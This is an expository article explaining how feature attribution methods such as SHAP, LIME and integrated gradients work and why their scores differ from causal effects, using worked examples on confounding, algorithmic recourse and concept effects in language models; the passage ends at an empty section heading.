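# Feature importance and causation: what attributions show and what practitioners expect of them

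## Background: how attributions are computed and what a causal effect is

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a statistical model among the model's inputs, which machine-learning researchers call features. For example, a hospital might use a model to score patients for risk from features such as age and blood pressure. An attribution method gives each feature a number for how much it counted towards one patient's score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, rank attribution among the main ways people examine complex models.

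*Causal dependence plots* observes that people often think causally about how an output depends on its inputs. Someone who sees a large attribution score for blood pressure may infer that blood pressure contributes to the risk and that lowering it would help. These are claims for causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what would happen if someone changed something in the world. The score comes from a different body of theory, attribution, which analyzes a function that has already been fitted.

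### Scoring the inputs of a model

A predictive model is a function f that a learning algorithm chooses using past cases, in which the features x₁, …, x_d and the outcome Y are both recorded. The aim is for f(x) to be close to Y on new cases. This does not require the features to cause the outcome, so a feature that is only correlated with Y can be as useful for prediction as one that causes it.

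The easiest model to interpret is a linear one, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Each weight β_j is how much the prediction changes when feature j increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. The size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. For example, a weight of 0.3 per year of age becomes 0.025 per month. People commonly read the size of a weight as the feature's importance, but weights are comparable only between features on a common scale.

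Permutation importance works for any model and describes a whole dataset instead of one case. The analyst shuffles one feature's column, so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can even fall below 1, for instance when the model treats a feature as raising the outcome although the two are negatively correlated. A known problem is that shuffling can pair an infant's age with an adult's height, so the model must predict for people unlike any in its training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance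 Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider the scores flawed for this reason and propose restricted versions that reduce or remove the problem.

Partial dependence, which goes back to Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, yields a curve instead of a single score. To get the height of the curve at age 60, the analyst sets everyone's age to 60, leaves all their other features alone, runs the model on these altered records and averages the predictions. Repeating this at every age traces the curve. In symbols, for a feature or group of features S and the remaining features C,

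$$PD_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big],$$

where the average runs over the values of X_C in the whole population.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a document, and record the model's output for each. They then fit a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and present its few coefficients as the explanation. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.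 This finding about the classifier was sound, and it required no assumption about what makes someone an atheist.

A neural network is approximately linear very near any input, and the gradient (the derivatives of the output with respect to each input) gives the weights of this linear approximation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of an image classifier's score and displayed its size at each pixel as a "saliency map". The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels.

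Gradients can miss a feature that matters, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input function that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral reference input x′ such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

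$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the reference.

### The Shapley value

The most widely studied attributions come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered a group of players who earn a joint payoff and worked out how to divide it among them. For attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The analyst first needs a value function v, a rule that assigns an output to every subset S of the features, namely what the model is taken to output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

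$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where N is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins a group S that is already known. The fraction in front has a simple meaning: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival, taken over all possible orders.

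Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total payoff, players who contribute equally to every group must receive equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff must receive nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares must add too. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the result to predictive models under the name SHAP. They also showed that six earlier methods, including LIME, have the same form, a base value plus one term per feature. Within that form, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy their versions of the requirements. The proof applies to a given value function and does not determine which one to use.

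A common choice is marginal filling-in. The known features keep the person's own values, the missing ones take values drawn from their overall distribution, and v(S) is the average of the model's outputs, which makes it the partial dependence function of S evaluated at that person. (Conditional filling-in draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones instead, and gives different scores when features are correlated.)

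A model with two features is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a hospital computes a risk score as

f = 2 + 0.3 × age + 0.1 × blood pressure,

and that its patients have an average age of 50 and an average blood pressure of 130. One patient is 60 years old with a blood pressure of 120. The value function has four entries:

| Known features | Calculation | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 130 | 30 |
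| age | 2 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 130 | 33 |
| blood pressure | 2 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 120 | 29 |
| both | 2 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 120 | 32 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Adding age first raises the output from 30 to 33, and adding it second raises the output from 29 to 32, so its Shapley value is ½(3 + 3) = 3. Adding blood pressure first lowers the output from 30 to 29, and adding it second lowers the output from 33 to 32, so its value is ½(−1 − 1) = −1. The two values sum to 2, which is the difference between this patient's score of 32 and the average of 30.

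Age received the same credit in both orders, and in a linear model that always happens. Letting feature j join any group replaces its average contribution β_j E[X_j] with its actual one, β_j x_j, and leaves every other term alone. The bracket in the formula is the same for every S, and so is its average:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

The score is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Lundberg and Lee derived this formula for independent features, but *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) states it for marginal filling-in generally, since the average of a linear function depends only on the averages of its inputs. Blood pressure scored −1 in the example, despite its positive weight, because the patient's pressure is below average. A patient with the average pressure of 130 would get a score of zero for it, however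 large the weight.

When features interact, the order in which they are added matters and methods begin to disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, and explain its output at (1, 3) relative to (0, 0). Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the input raised second gets credit for the whole change of 1. Averaging over both orders gives each input a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where x₁ is always the smaller input, so it assigns x₁ all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The choice of reference point matters as much. Sarpong and Commey use integrated gradients to explain the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Relative to (0, 0), the two inputs split the credit evenly, but relative to (1, 0), all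 of it goes to x₂, the only input that differs.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey regard as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software therefore samples feature orders at random or exploits the structure of particular models, such as decision trees. To describe a model as a whole, analysts usually average the absolute values of the scores over many cases, which *midr* (2025) lists as SHAP importance. This average ignores direction, so a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can still rank highest.

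### Causal graphs and interventions

Computing an attribution requires only the function f and some data to fill in missing features, but computing a causal effect requires an account of how the data came about. This account is usually a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A structural causal model, as defined in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), adds an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out.

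Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, supply a small example. A patient ignores the instruction to fast and eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose G follows

G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25), Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of the patients and has nothing to do with what they ate. The graph is C → G ← Y. One could rearrange the equation to put Y on the left, and the algebra would be correct, but diabetes would not thereby become something that glucose brings about. The direction is part of what the model asserts.

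An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and removes all arrows into X from the graph, because X's usual causes no longer determine its value. If every patient fasts, do(C = 0), average glucose drops from 115 to 91. If a doctor instead uses a drip to bring everyone's glucose to 150, do(G = 150), the share of patients with diabetes stays at 15%, because the drip doesn't affect Y. Among patients whose glucose is 150 without intervention, Martin and Haufe's numbers imply a diabetes rate of about 92%. The two figures differ because a glucose reading of 150 is evidence of diabetes, but raising glucose to 150 doesn't cause diabetes in this model.

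Structural models can also answer questions about what would have happened to one individual. Suppose a patient without diabetes ate 100 units of carbohydrate and had a reading of 130. The equation gives a noise term of 130 − 85 − 40 = 5. Keeping that 5 and setting C to 0 gives 90, the reading this patient would have had after fasting. Statisticians call this a counterfactual.

### Seeing and doing when there is a common cause

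The gap between observing and intervening is most treacherous when the two variables share a cause. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to healthier patients. The two treatments work equally well, yet the expensive one is associated with worse outcomes, because the people who receive it were worse off to begin with. A slight change to the story makes it sharper. Let the expensive treatment raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for everyone, and let 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, divide as follows:

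| | Expensive treatment | Cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

X is the treatment and Y is recovery (1 or 0). The bottom row contains the conditional averages, E[Y | X = expensive] = 0.58 and E[Y | X = cheap] = 0.72. A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone would learn these numbers, and would correctly predict a worse outcome for someone on the expensive treatment. To find the effect of an intervention, we calculate how many of the 1,000 patients would recover if all of them got the same treatment. The expensive one would cure half of the 500 severe cases and 90% of the 500 mild ones, 700 in all, so E[Y | do(X = expensive)] = 0.70. The cheap one would cure 200 severe cases and 400 mild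 ones, so E[Y | do(X = cheap)] = 0.60. The expensive treatment is therefore associated with a recovery rate 14 points lower than the cheap one's, even though its effect is to raise recovery by 10 points.

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment and the outcome, which makes them associated beyond any effect of one on the other. Adding more patients would not help, since the bottom row would still show 58% and 72% with a million patients in the same proportions.

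### Mediators, colliders and the backdoor formula

Two other positions in a graph matter as much as the confounder's. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Suppose that each weekly hour of exercise lowers body weight by 2 kg, that each kilogram lost lowers blood pressure by 1 point, and that exercise also lowers blood pressure by 1 point per hour through other channels. Weight is then a mediator between exercise and blood pressure. The total effect of exercise is the change in the outcome when someone intervenes on exercise and everything downstream follows, which is 3 points per hour. The direct effect is the change when someone intervenes on exercise while also holding the mediator fixed, which is 1 point. For an outcome Y, a cause X and a mediator M, the two definitions are

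$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x')],$$

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x, M = m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x', M = m)].$$

In a linear model such as this one, the direct effect is the same at every m, but when X and M interact, it can vary with the level at which M is held. Which effect to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to exercise needs the total effect, while a physiologist studying the channels that bypass M needs the direct effect.

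A collider is a common effect of two variables, as glucose is of breakfast and diabetes. A collider creates no association between its causes when left alone, but selecting on it or holding it fixed can. Take two patients with the same reading of 125. If one of them ate 100 units of carbohydrate, breakfast explains the reading completely, and diabetes is very unlikely. The other ate nothing, and only diabetes or an extreme stroke of noise could have pushed the reading so high. Among patients with equal glucose, then, a big breakfast goes with less diabetes, although breakfast has no influence on diabetes whatever. (A feature that improves prediction in this roundabout way, by removing noise from another feature, is a suppressor.)

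These positions decide which variables an analyst should control for when no experiment is available. Association can travel between X and Y along any path in the graph, whichever way its arrows point. Controlling for a mediator or a common cause on a path blocks it. A collider blocks its path by itself, and controlling for it, or for something it causes, may open the path again. A backdoor path is one that begins with an arrow into X, such as treatment ← severity → recovery. Let Z be a set of measured variables that X does not influence and that blocks every backdoor path from X to Y. Then

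$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\; P(Z = z).$$

This is the backdoor adjustment formula, and Z is a valid adjustment set. The treatment example used it to get 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.70 for the expensive treatment. The ordinary conditional average differs only in its weights, which are P(Z = z | X = x) instead of P(Z = z). Severe cases make up 80% of those on the expensive treatment, so the conditional average is 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.58.

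The set Z need not contain the confounder itself. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, draw a graph in which an unmeasured common cause influences three features, and only those features act on the outcome. Adjusting for the second and third features is enough to recover the effect of the first, because every backdoor path runs through one of them. Using the formula requires data in which each value of X under comparison occurs at every level of Z. Most importantly, it requires the right graph, which generally can't be determined from data alone. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with a network linking season, rain, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. A version with reversed arrows, in which slipperiness causes rain, implies the same statistical independences as the sensible one, so choosing between them requires background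 knowledge about rain and pavements.

Attributions and causal effects are easily confused because words such as "importance", "driver" and "contribution" can describe both. A feature can be important to a model's accuracy or important in causing the outcome. Fisher and colleagues chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" to make clear that they meant importance to the model's accuracy.

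## Three effects a feature can have

Someone who says that income matters in a loan model may be making any of three causal claims. The first is that the model might give a different score if the income field contained a different number. The second is that an applicant who earned more might get a different score. The third is that an applicant who earned more might be more likely to repay. Checking the first claim takes only a computer. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data* that anyone who has the model's function f can change an input and run it again. Checking claims about the outcome, such as the third, ordinarily requires data from the world.

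### True features and model inputs

The claims are easy to mix up because one symbol, X, usually stands for both a fact about a person and a number in a computer. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for the true feature X̃_j, such as what the applicant earns, and the input X_j, the number someone types into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, so the causal graph has an arrow from each true feature to its input, and arrows from all the inputs to the output Ŷ = f(X). Intervening on an input removes the arrow from the true feature, so changing the salary entered in the form doesn't change what the applicant earns.

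True features may cause one another, share hidden causes, or even result from the outcome that the model predicts. The inputs have no arrows among themselves, and they cause the output whatever the world is like, because the program computes one from the other. When an analyst sets the inputs in a group S and leaves the remaining inputs C alone, C therefore keeps its usual distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_C)].$$

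This is the partial dependence function again, and computing it requires no knowledge of how income, savings and age influence each other.

Let Y be the actual outcome, for instance 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. Changing feature j from x to x′ then has three effects. The **input effect** is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(X_j = x')] - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(X_j = x)],$$

the **real-world effect on the prediction** is

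$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(\tilde X_j = x')] - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(\tilde X_j = x)],$$

and the **real-world effect on the outcome** is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\tilde X_j = x')] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\tilde X_j = x)].$$

These are population averages. For one applicant, the input effect is the difference between two runs of the model with the other inputs held at that applicant's values. The real-world effects are counterfactuals that keep the applicant's own noise terms. The last expression contains neither f nor Ŷ, so it would have the same value if the bank had never built a model.

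Some researchers reject the separation of features from inputs. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, drop it deliberately, because they want an explanation to include influence that travels through other features. In one of their examples, season affects temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals as β times temperature, ignoring season. The input effect of season is zero. Yet if one unit of season changes temperature by α, it changes the prediction by αβ. They then reverse the arrow, so that the feature the model ignores is temperature and the one it uses is season (the model now predicts hotel occupancy). Changing the temperature doesn't change the season, so the real-world effect of the ignored feature on the prediction is zero. The two cases can have the same f and the same joint distribution of features, so f and the data together don't determine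 this effect. It also requires the causal graph. (Marginal Shapley values are built from input effects, and the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues from real-world effects on the prediction.)

### A loan application

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give a numerical loan example in *Algorithmic Recourse*. A bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their account balance and approves the loan if the total is at least $225,000. One applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance.

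| Change | Salary entered | Balance entered | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Rejected |
| Somebody alters the salary field | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Rejected |
| The applicant gets a raise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approved |

An extra $10,000 in salary has an input effect of $10,000 on the prediction and a real-world effect of $25,000. Someone relying on the input effect would advise this applicant to aim for a salary of $100,000, when $85,000 is enough.

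Knock-on changes can also work against the applicant. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stays the same, the applicant needs half a unit more income. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α), which is a full unit when α is one half. When α is 1 or more, no increase is large enough. The result also depends on how the applicant earns more, because a raise and a new job are different interventions with different effects on the score. Kaddour and colleagues describe an applicant who is advised to increase their income and does so by changing jobs. This resets "years of employment" to zero, and the applicant is turned down again.

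The salary and savings equations don't determine whether a raise makes repayment more likely. Suppose savings protect borrowers against missed payments, each additional $1,000 saved raises the chance of repayment by 2 percentage points, and salary affects repayment only through savings. The $10,000 raise then adds $3,000 to savings and 6 percentage points to the chance of repayment. Now suppose instead that savings have no effect on repayment, and that careful people tend to earn more, save more and repay more reliably. Carefulness is then a confounder, and the raise doesn't change the chance of repayment. In both cases, the bank's score predicts repayment and the raise increases the score by $25,000.

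Even a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily show how changing a feature would affect the outcome. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of stroke as 15%, which is the true probability given the patient's features. Changing one of those features in reality may change others, and the model may have learned a spurious correlation. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the example of ice cream and drownings. Entering higher ice cream sales raises the predicted number of drownings, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause people to drown. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines business research, reports that applied papers typically move from statements about the prediction to statements about the outcome without saying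 so.

### Birth years and symptoms

A clerk can type a different birth year into a form, so birth year has an input effect like any other field. It is less clear what it would mean for the applicant to have been born in another year. Mase and colleagues recall a maxim that the statistician Paul Holland discussed in 1986, "no causation without manipulation". It means that a variable nobody could change even in principle has no causal effect to estimate. Kenneth Bollen and Judea Pearl replied in 2013 that the moon would then not cause the tides. Both real-world effects of birth year are undefined under the maxim, but on Pearl's view an analyst can still write do(birth year = 1970) in a structural model and work out the effects on income and savings, although nobody could carry out the intervention.

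The dispute hardly matters for practical advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) assigns an infinite cost to changing age or gender in its loan model, so its method never recommends changing them. An explanation of a past decision can't leave such features out so easily, because the model may well have used them.

With a symptom, all three effects are well defined, but they differ. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid when they have no recent test. Infection causes coughing, so a cough is good evidence of infection as long as nobody tampers with it, and the model rates visitors who cough as riskier. A visitor who takes cough drops actually coughs less, which changes the input and the prediction but not the infection.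 The input effect and the real-world effect on the prediction are both sizable, while the real-world effect on the outcome is zero. Vaccination, by contrast, can change the infection risk. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) gives the general rule that variables which don't cause the target can still cause the prediction.

### Algorithmic recourse

People do tamper with the evidence when a decision depends on it. Algorithmic recourse studies what a rejected person could do to get a better decision. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing a recommendation, each of which looks for the option that takes the least effort while meeting some condition. In the paper's notation, x is the applicant's current features, L̂ is 1 if the model accepts, and L is 1 if the applicant is qualified.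 The superscript p marks values after the applicant takes action a, and t is the required probability of success.

| Method | Condition | Corresponding effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | $\hat L(x') = 1$ | Input effect |
| Causal recourse | $P(\hat L(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t$ | Real-world effect on the prediction |
| Improvement-focused recourse | $P(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t$ | Real-world effect on the outcome |

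The first two conditions allow what this literature calls gaming, an action that improves the decision without improving the applicant. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In König and colleagues' example, a company screens applicants for a programming job with a model that has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of already being able to, and applicants can fake it with free tools that submit changes every day.

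Faking GitHub activity works until so many applicants do it that the activity no longer predicts skill. When the company then refits its model on recent applicants, the model rejects those who followed the advice. König and colleagues simulated this using real college admissions data and a model that predicts first-year grades. After refitting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for applicants who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but did not fall for those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The simulation made acting on an effect of the outcome the easier choice, so the size of the drop partly reflects the design.

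Acting on a real cause isn't always safe either. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts them all. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and these people also tend to lack autonomy, which the model doesn't observe. If they all get degrees, the example's equations imply that only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once a fifth of the training data comes from these people, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

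The bank or employer could instead stop using features that are easy to fake, though its model would lose some accuracy. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup prefer to keep the predictive features and restrict the advice. They argue that a lender who promises approval for an action that improves nothing has committed itself to misclassifying people. They concede that gaming can be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Someone who wants to contest a decision, rather than reverse it by their own effort, needs to know what the model relied on, so the input effect is relevant again.

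Even a correct causal model may not predict what will happen to one person next time. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who skipped office hours, failed an exam and will retake it in two weeks. The student's ability will be much the same, but sleep and stress may differ. So "you would have passed if you had gone to office hours" can be true even if "you will pass if you go" is false.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

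All three effects concern what a change would do. A feature attribution starts with a result that has already occurred and divides responsibility for it among the features. Statisticians distinguish between studying the effects of causes and the causes of effects, and Mase and colleagues place variable importance in the latter category.

They give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes. It seems fair to say that an issue that lost her 11,000 votes lost her the election, but the same may be true of nine other issues. We can know the effect of each issue and still not know which one was "the reason". The rejected loan raises the same difficulty. With the other input unchanged, $25,000 more in the salary field or $5,000 more in the balance field would have produced an approval, but these two facts don't determine how much of the rejection to blame on salary.

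Which variable is more important can also depend on who else is in the population. Mase and colleagues suppose that 90% of unvaccinated people and 3% of vaccinated people catch measles when exposed, and that nobody catches it without exposure. With these same probabilities, exposure is more important in a population where almost everyone is unvaccinated and unexposed, while immunity is more important where almost everyone is vaccinated and exposed.

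Causes also have causes, and there is no obvious rule for how far back to go. Cold weather may explain a day's low bicycle rentals, and winter explains the cold weather. Shapley values divide the credit by convention. Mase and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can't be judged by how well they recover a known true answer, as prediction methods can, because they differ mainly in how they define the answer. An input effect, however, has a correct value that anyone with the model can check.

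### Concepts in text and images

A language model's inputs are words or pieces of words, and an image classifier's are pixels. Deleting a word or darkening a pixel has an input effect, but people usually want to know about a concept, such as whether an applicant's gender influenced a model's assessment of a CV. A concept can be spread over many words, and changing it in the world would also change other things the text mentions.

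Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the causal effect of a concept C on a model f as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)],$$

where X is the whole text. This corresponds to the real-world effect on the prediction, since the change spreads to other concepts before anyone writes the text. To make the effect measurable, they built three artificial worlds from explicit causal graphs. In one of them, gender influences an applicant's quality rating only through variables such as education and work experience. The procedure changes gender, recalculates everything downstream with the noise terms fixed, and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a new personal statement with the same persona and template. The model under study then reads both versions.

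Because the worlds are artificial, Toker and colleagues could also compute the concept's effect on the outcome. They measured this effect and the effect on a model's prediction by adding up the absolute changes in probability over the possible ratings. Changing an applicant's age had an effect of 0.91 on the true rating, but only 0.36 to 0.61 on the predictions of five models. Changing race had an effect of 0.64 on the true rating, 0.72 on the predictions of a small model trained on the data, and 0.42 on those of GPT-4o, which had no such training. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers had deliberately made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. In a medical world where diseases cause symptoms, adding or removing a headache shifted the five models' predictions by 0.36 to 0.53, although doing so cannot change the disease.

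The benchmark also shows why editing a text differs from changing the world behind it. A popular way to estimate a concept's effect is to have a language model rewrite the text with the concept altered. This method beat others on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where human editors wrote the comparison texts, but on LIBERTy it ranked pairs of effects correctly only 49% of the time. The best method, which searched for an otherwise similar existing text with the other value of the concept, reached 74%. Toker and colleagues suggest that existing texts do better because they come from the same process as the data, whereas a rewrite imitates what a human editor would do.

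Researchers who work with images face the same choice. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) contrasts the causal effect of a concept, which requires an intervention, with concept activation vectors, which measure a network's sensitivity to a concept through correlations. It also describes a method that checks a vision-language model's verbal explanation by editing the image. Removing a person's glasses from the image without changing any other pixels gives the input effect of a group of pixels. That effect approximates the real-world effect on the prediction only if taking off the glasses would change nothing else in the picture.

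*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how faithfully a language model explains its own answers. It gives each concept in a question two scores, one for the concept's causal effect on the model's answer and one for the effect that the model's explanations imply, based on how often they cite the concept as an influence. The more closely the scores match, the more faithful the explanations. Both scores concern the answer, so if a model bases its diagnosis on a headache and its explanation cites the headache, the explanation can be entirely faithful even though the headache did not cause the disease.

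## Whether attributions measure a feature's effect on the model's output

The input effect is the weakest of the causal claims and the easiest to check, but attribution scores can still get it wrong. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the output, and a feature with a positive score does not necessarily push the output up. Some of these failures come from the way software fills in missing features, which researchers have disputed since 2019. Others come from the averaging in Shapley's formula, and no way of filling in features removes them.

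### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Conditional and marginal filling-in correspond to two value functions. With C standing for the features outside S, they are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_C)].$$

The conditional rule averages over people who share this person's values for the features in S, while the marginal rule averages over everybody after replacing their features in S with this person's values. Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional rule but computed the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. In general the rules agree only under that assumption, as Sarpong and Commey note, so other researchers tried to approximate the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues thought the conditional averages were the wrong quantity to estimate.

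Their example is a model that ignores the second of its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Half of the population is at (0, 0) and half is at (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. The model outputs 1 for a person at (1, 1), and its average output over the population is ½.

| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

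The rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The conditional average is then 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. The marginal average stays at ½, because setting everyone's x₂ to 1 doesn't change their x₁. Under the conditional rule, x₂ therefore contributes ½ when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its Shapley value is ¼, the same as that of x₁. Under the marginal rule, the Shapley value is 0 for x₂ and ½ for x₁.

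A nonzero conditional score therefore does not prove that the model uses a feature. This is consistent with Shapley's requirement that a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing, because the requirement applies to the value function v, not to the model f, and x₂ changes v under the conditional rule.

Features needn't be exact copies for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the score of x₁ is

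$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, x_2\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\beta_2\, x_1.$$

If β₁ is zero, the model does not use x₁, but x₁ still receives a score of ρβ₂x₁/2. For example, if the correlation ρ is 0.6, β₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1, the score is 0.3.

### The causal argument for marginal filling-in

Janzing and colleagues reach the marginal rule in three steps:

1. The thing to explain is the output of an algorithm, and the causes of that output are the algorithm's inputs. How the features influence each other in the world doesn't come into it.
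2. To find out what some inputs contribute, one should ask what happens when somebody sets them to this person's values. That is an intervention, do(X_S = x_S), and not an observation.
3. Setting some inputs leaves the rest alone. The rest keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves, and only their association with the inputs that somebody set disappears.

The average output after such an intervention is E[f(x_S, X_C)], which is the marginal rule. This argument depends on separating true features from model inputs. Heskes and colleagues reject that separation and hold that setting one feature may change others, so the marginal rule no longer follows.

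If one accepts the steps, the marginal rule has a useful consequence. Let R stand for the features that are neither in S nor equal to i. The change that feature i makes when it joins S is then

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) - f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\big].$$

The two model runs inside the bracket differ only in feature i, so every term in the Shapley formula is an average of input effects. A feature whose input never changes the output therefore gets a score of zero.

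Rozenfeld also argues against the conditional rule. With two features, the conditional score is the average of two scores, one computed as if x₁ caused x₂ and the other as if x₂ caused x₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the rule produces false causal effects from correlations, in both directions at once, and is "fundamentally flawed". This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal, but a weaker objection to using them only to learn what information a feature gives about the prediction.

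### Inputs that cannot occur

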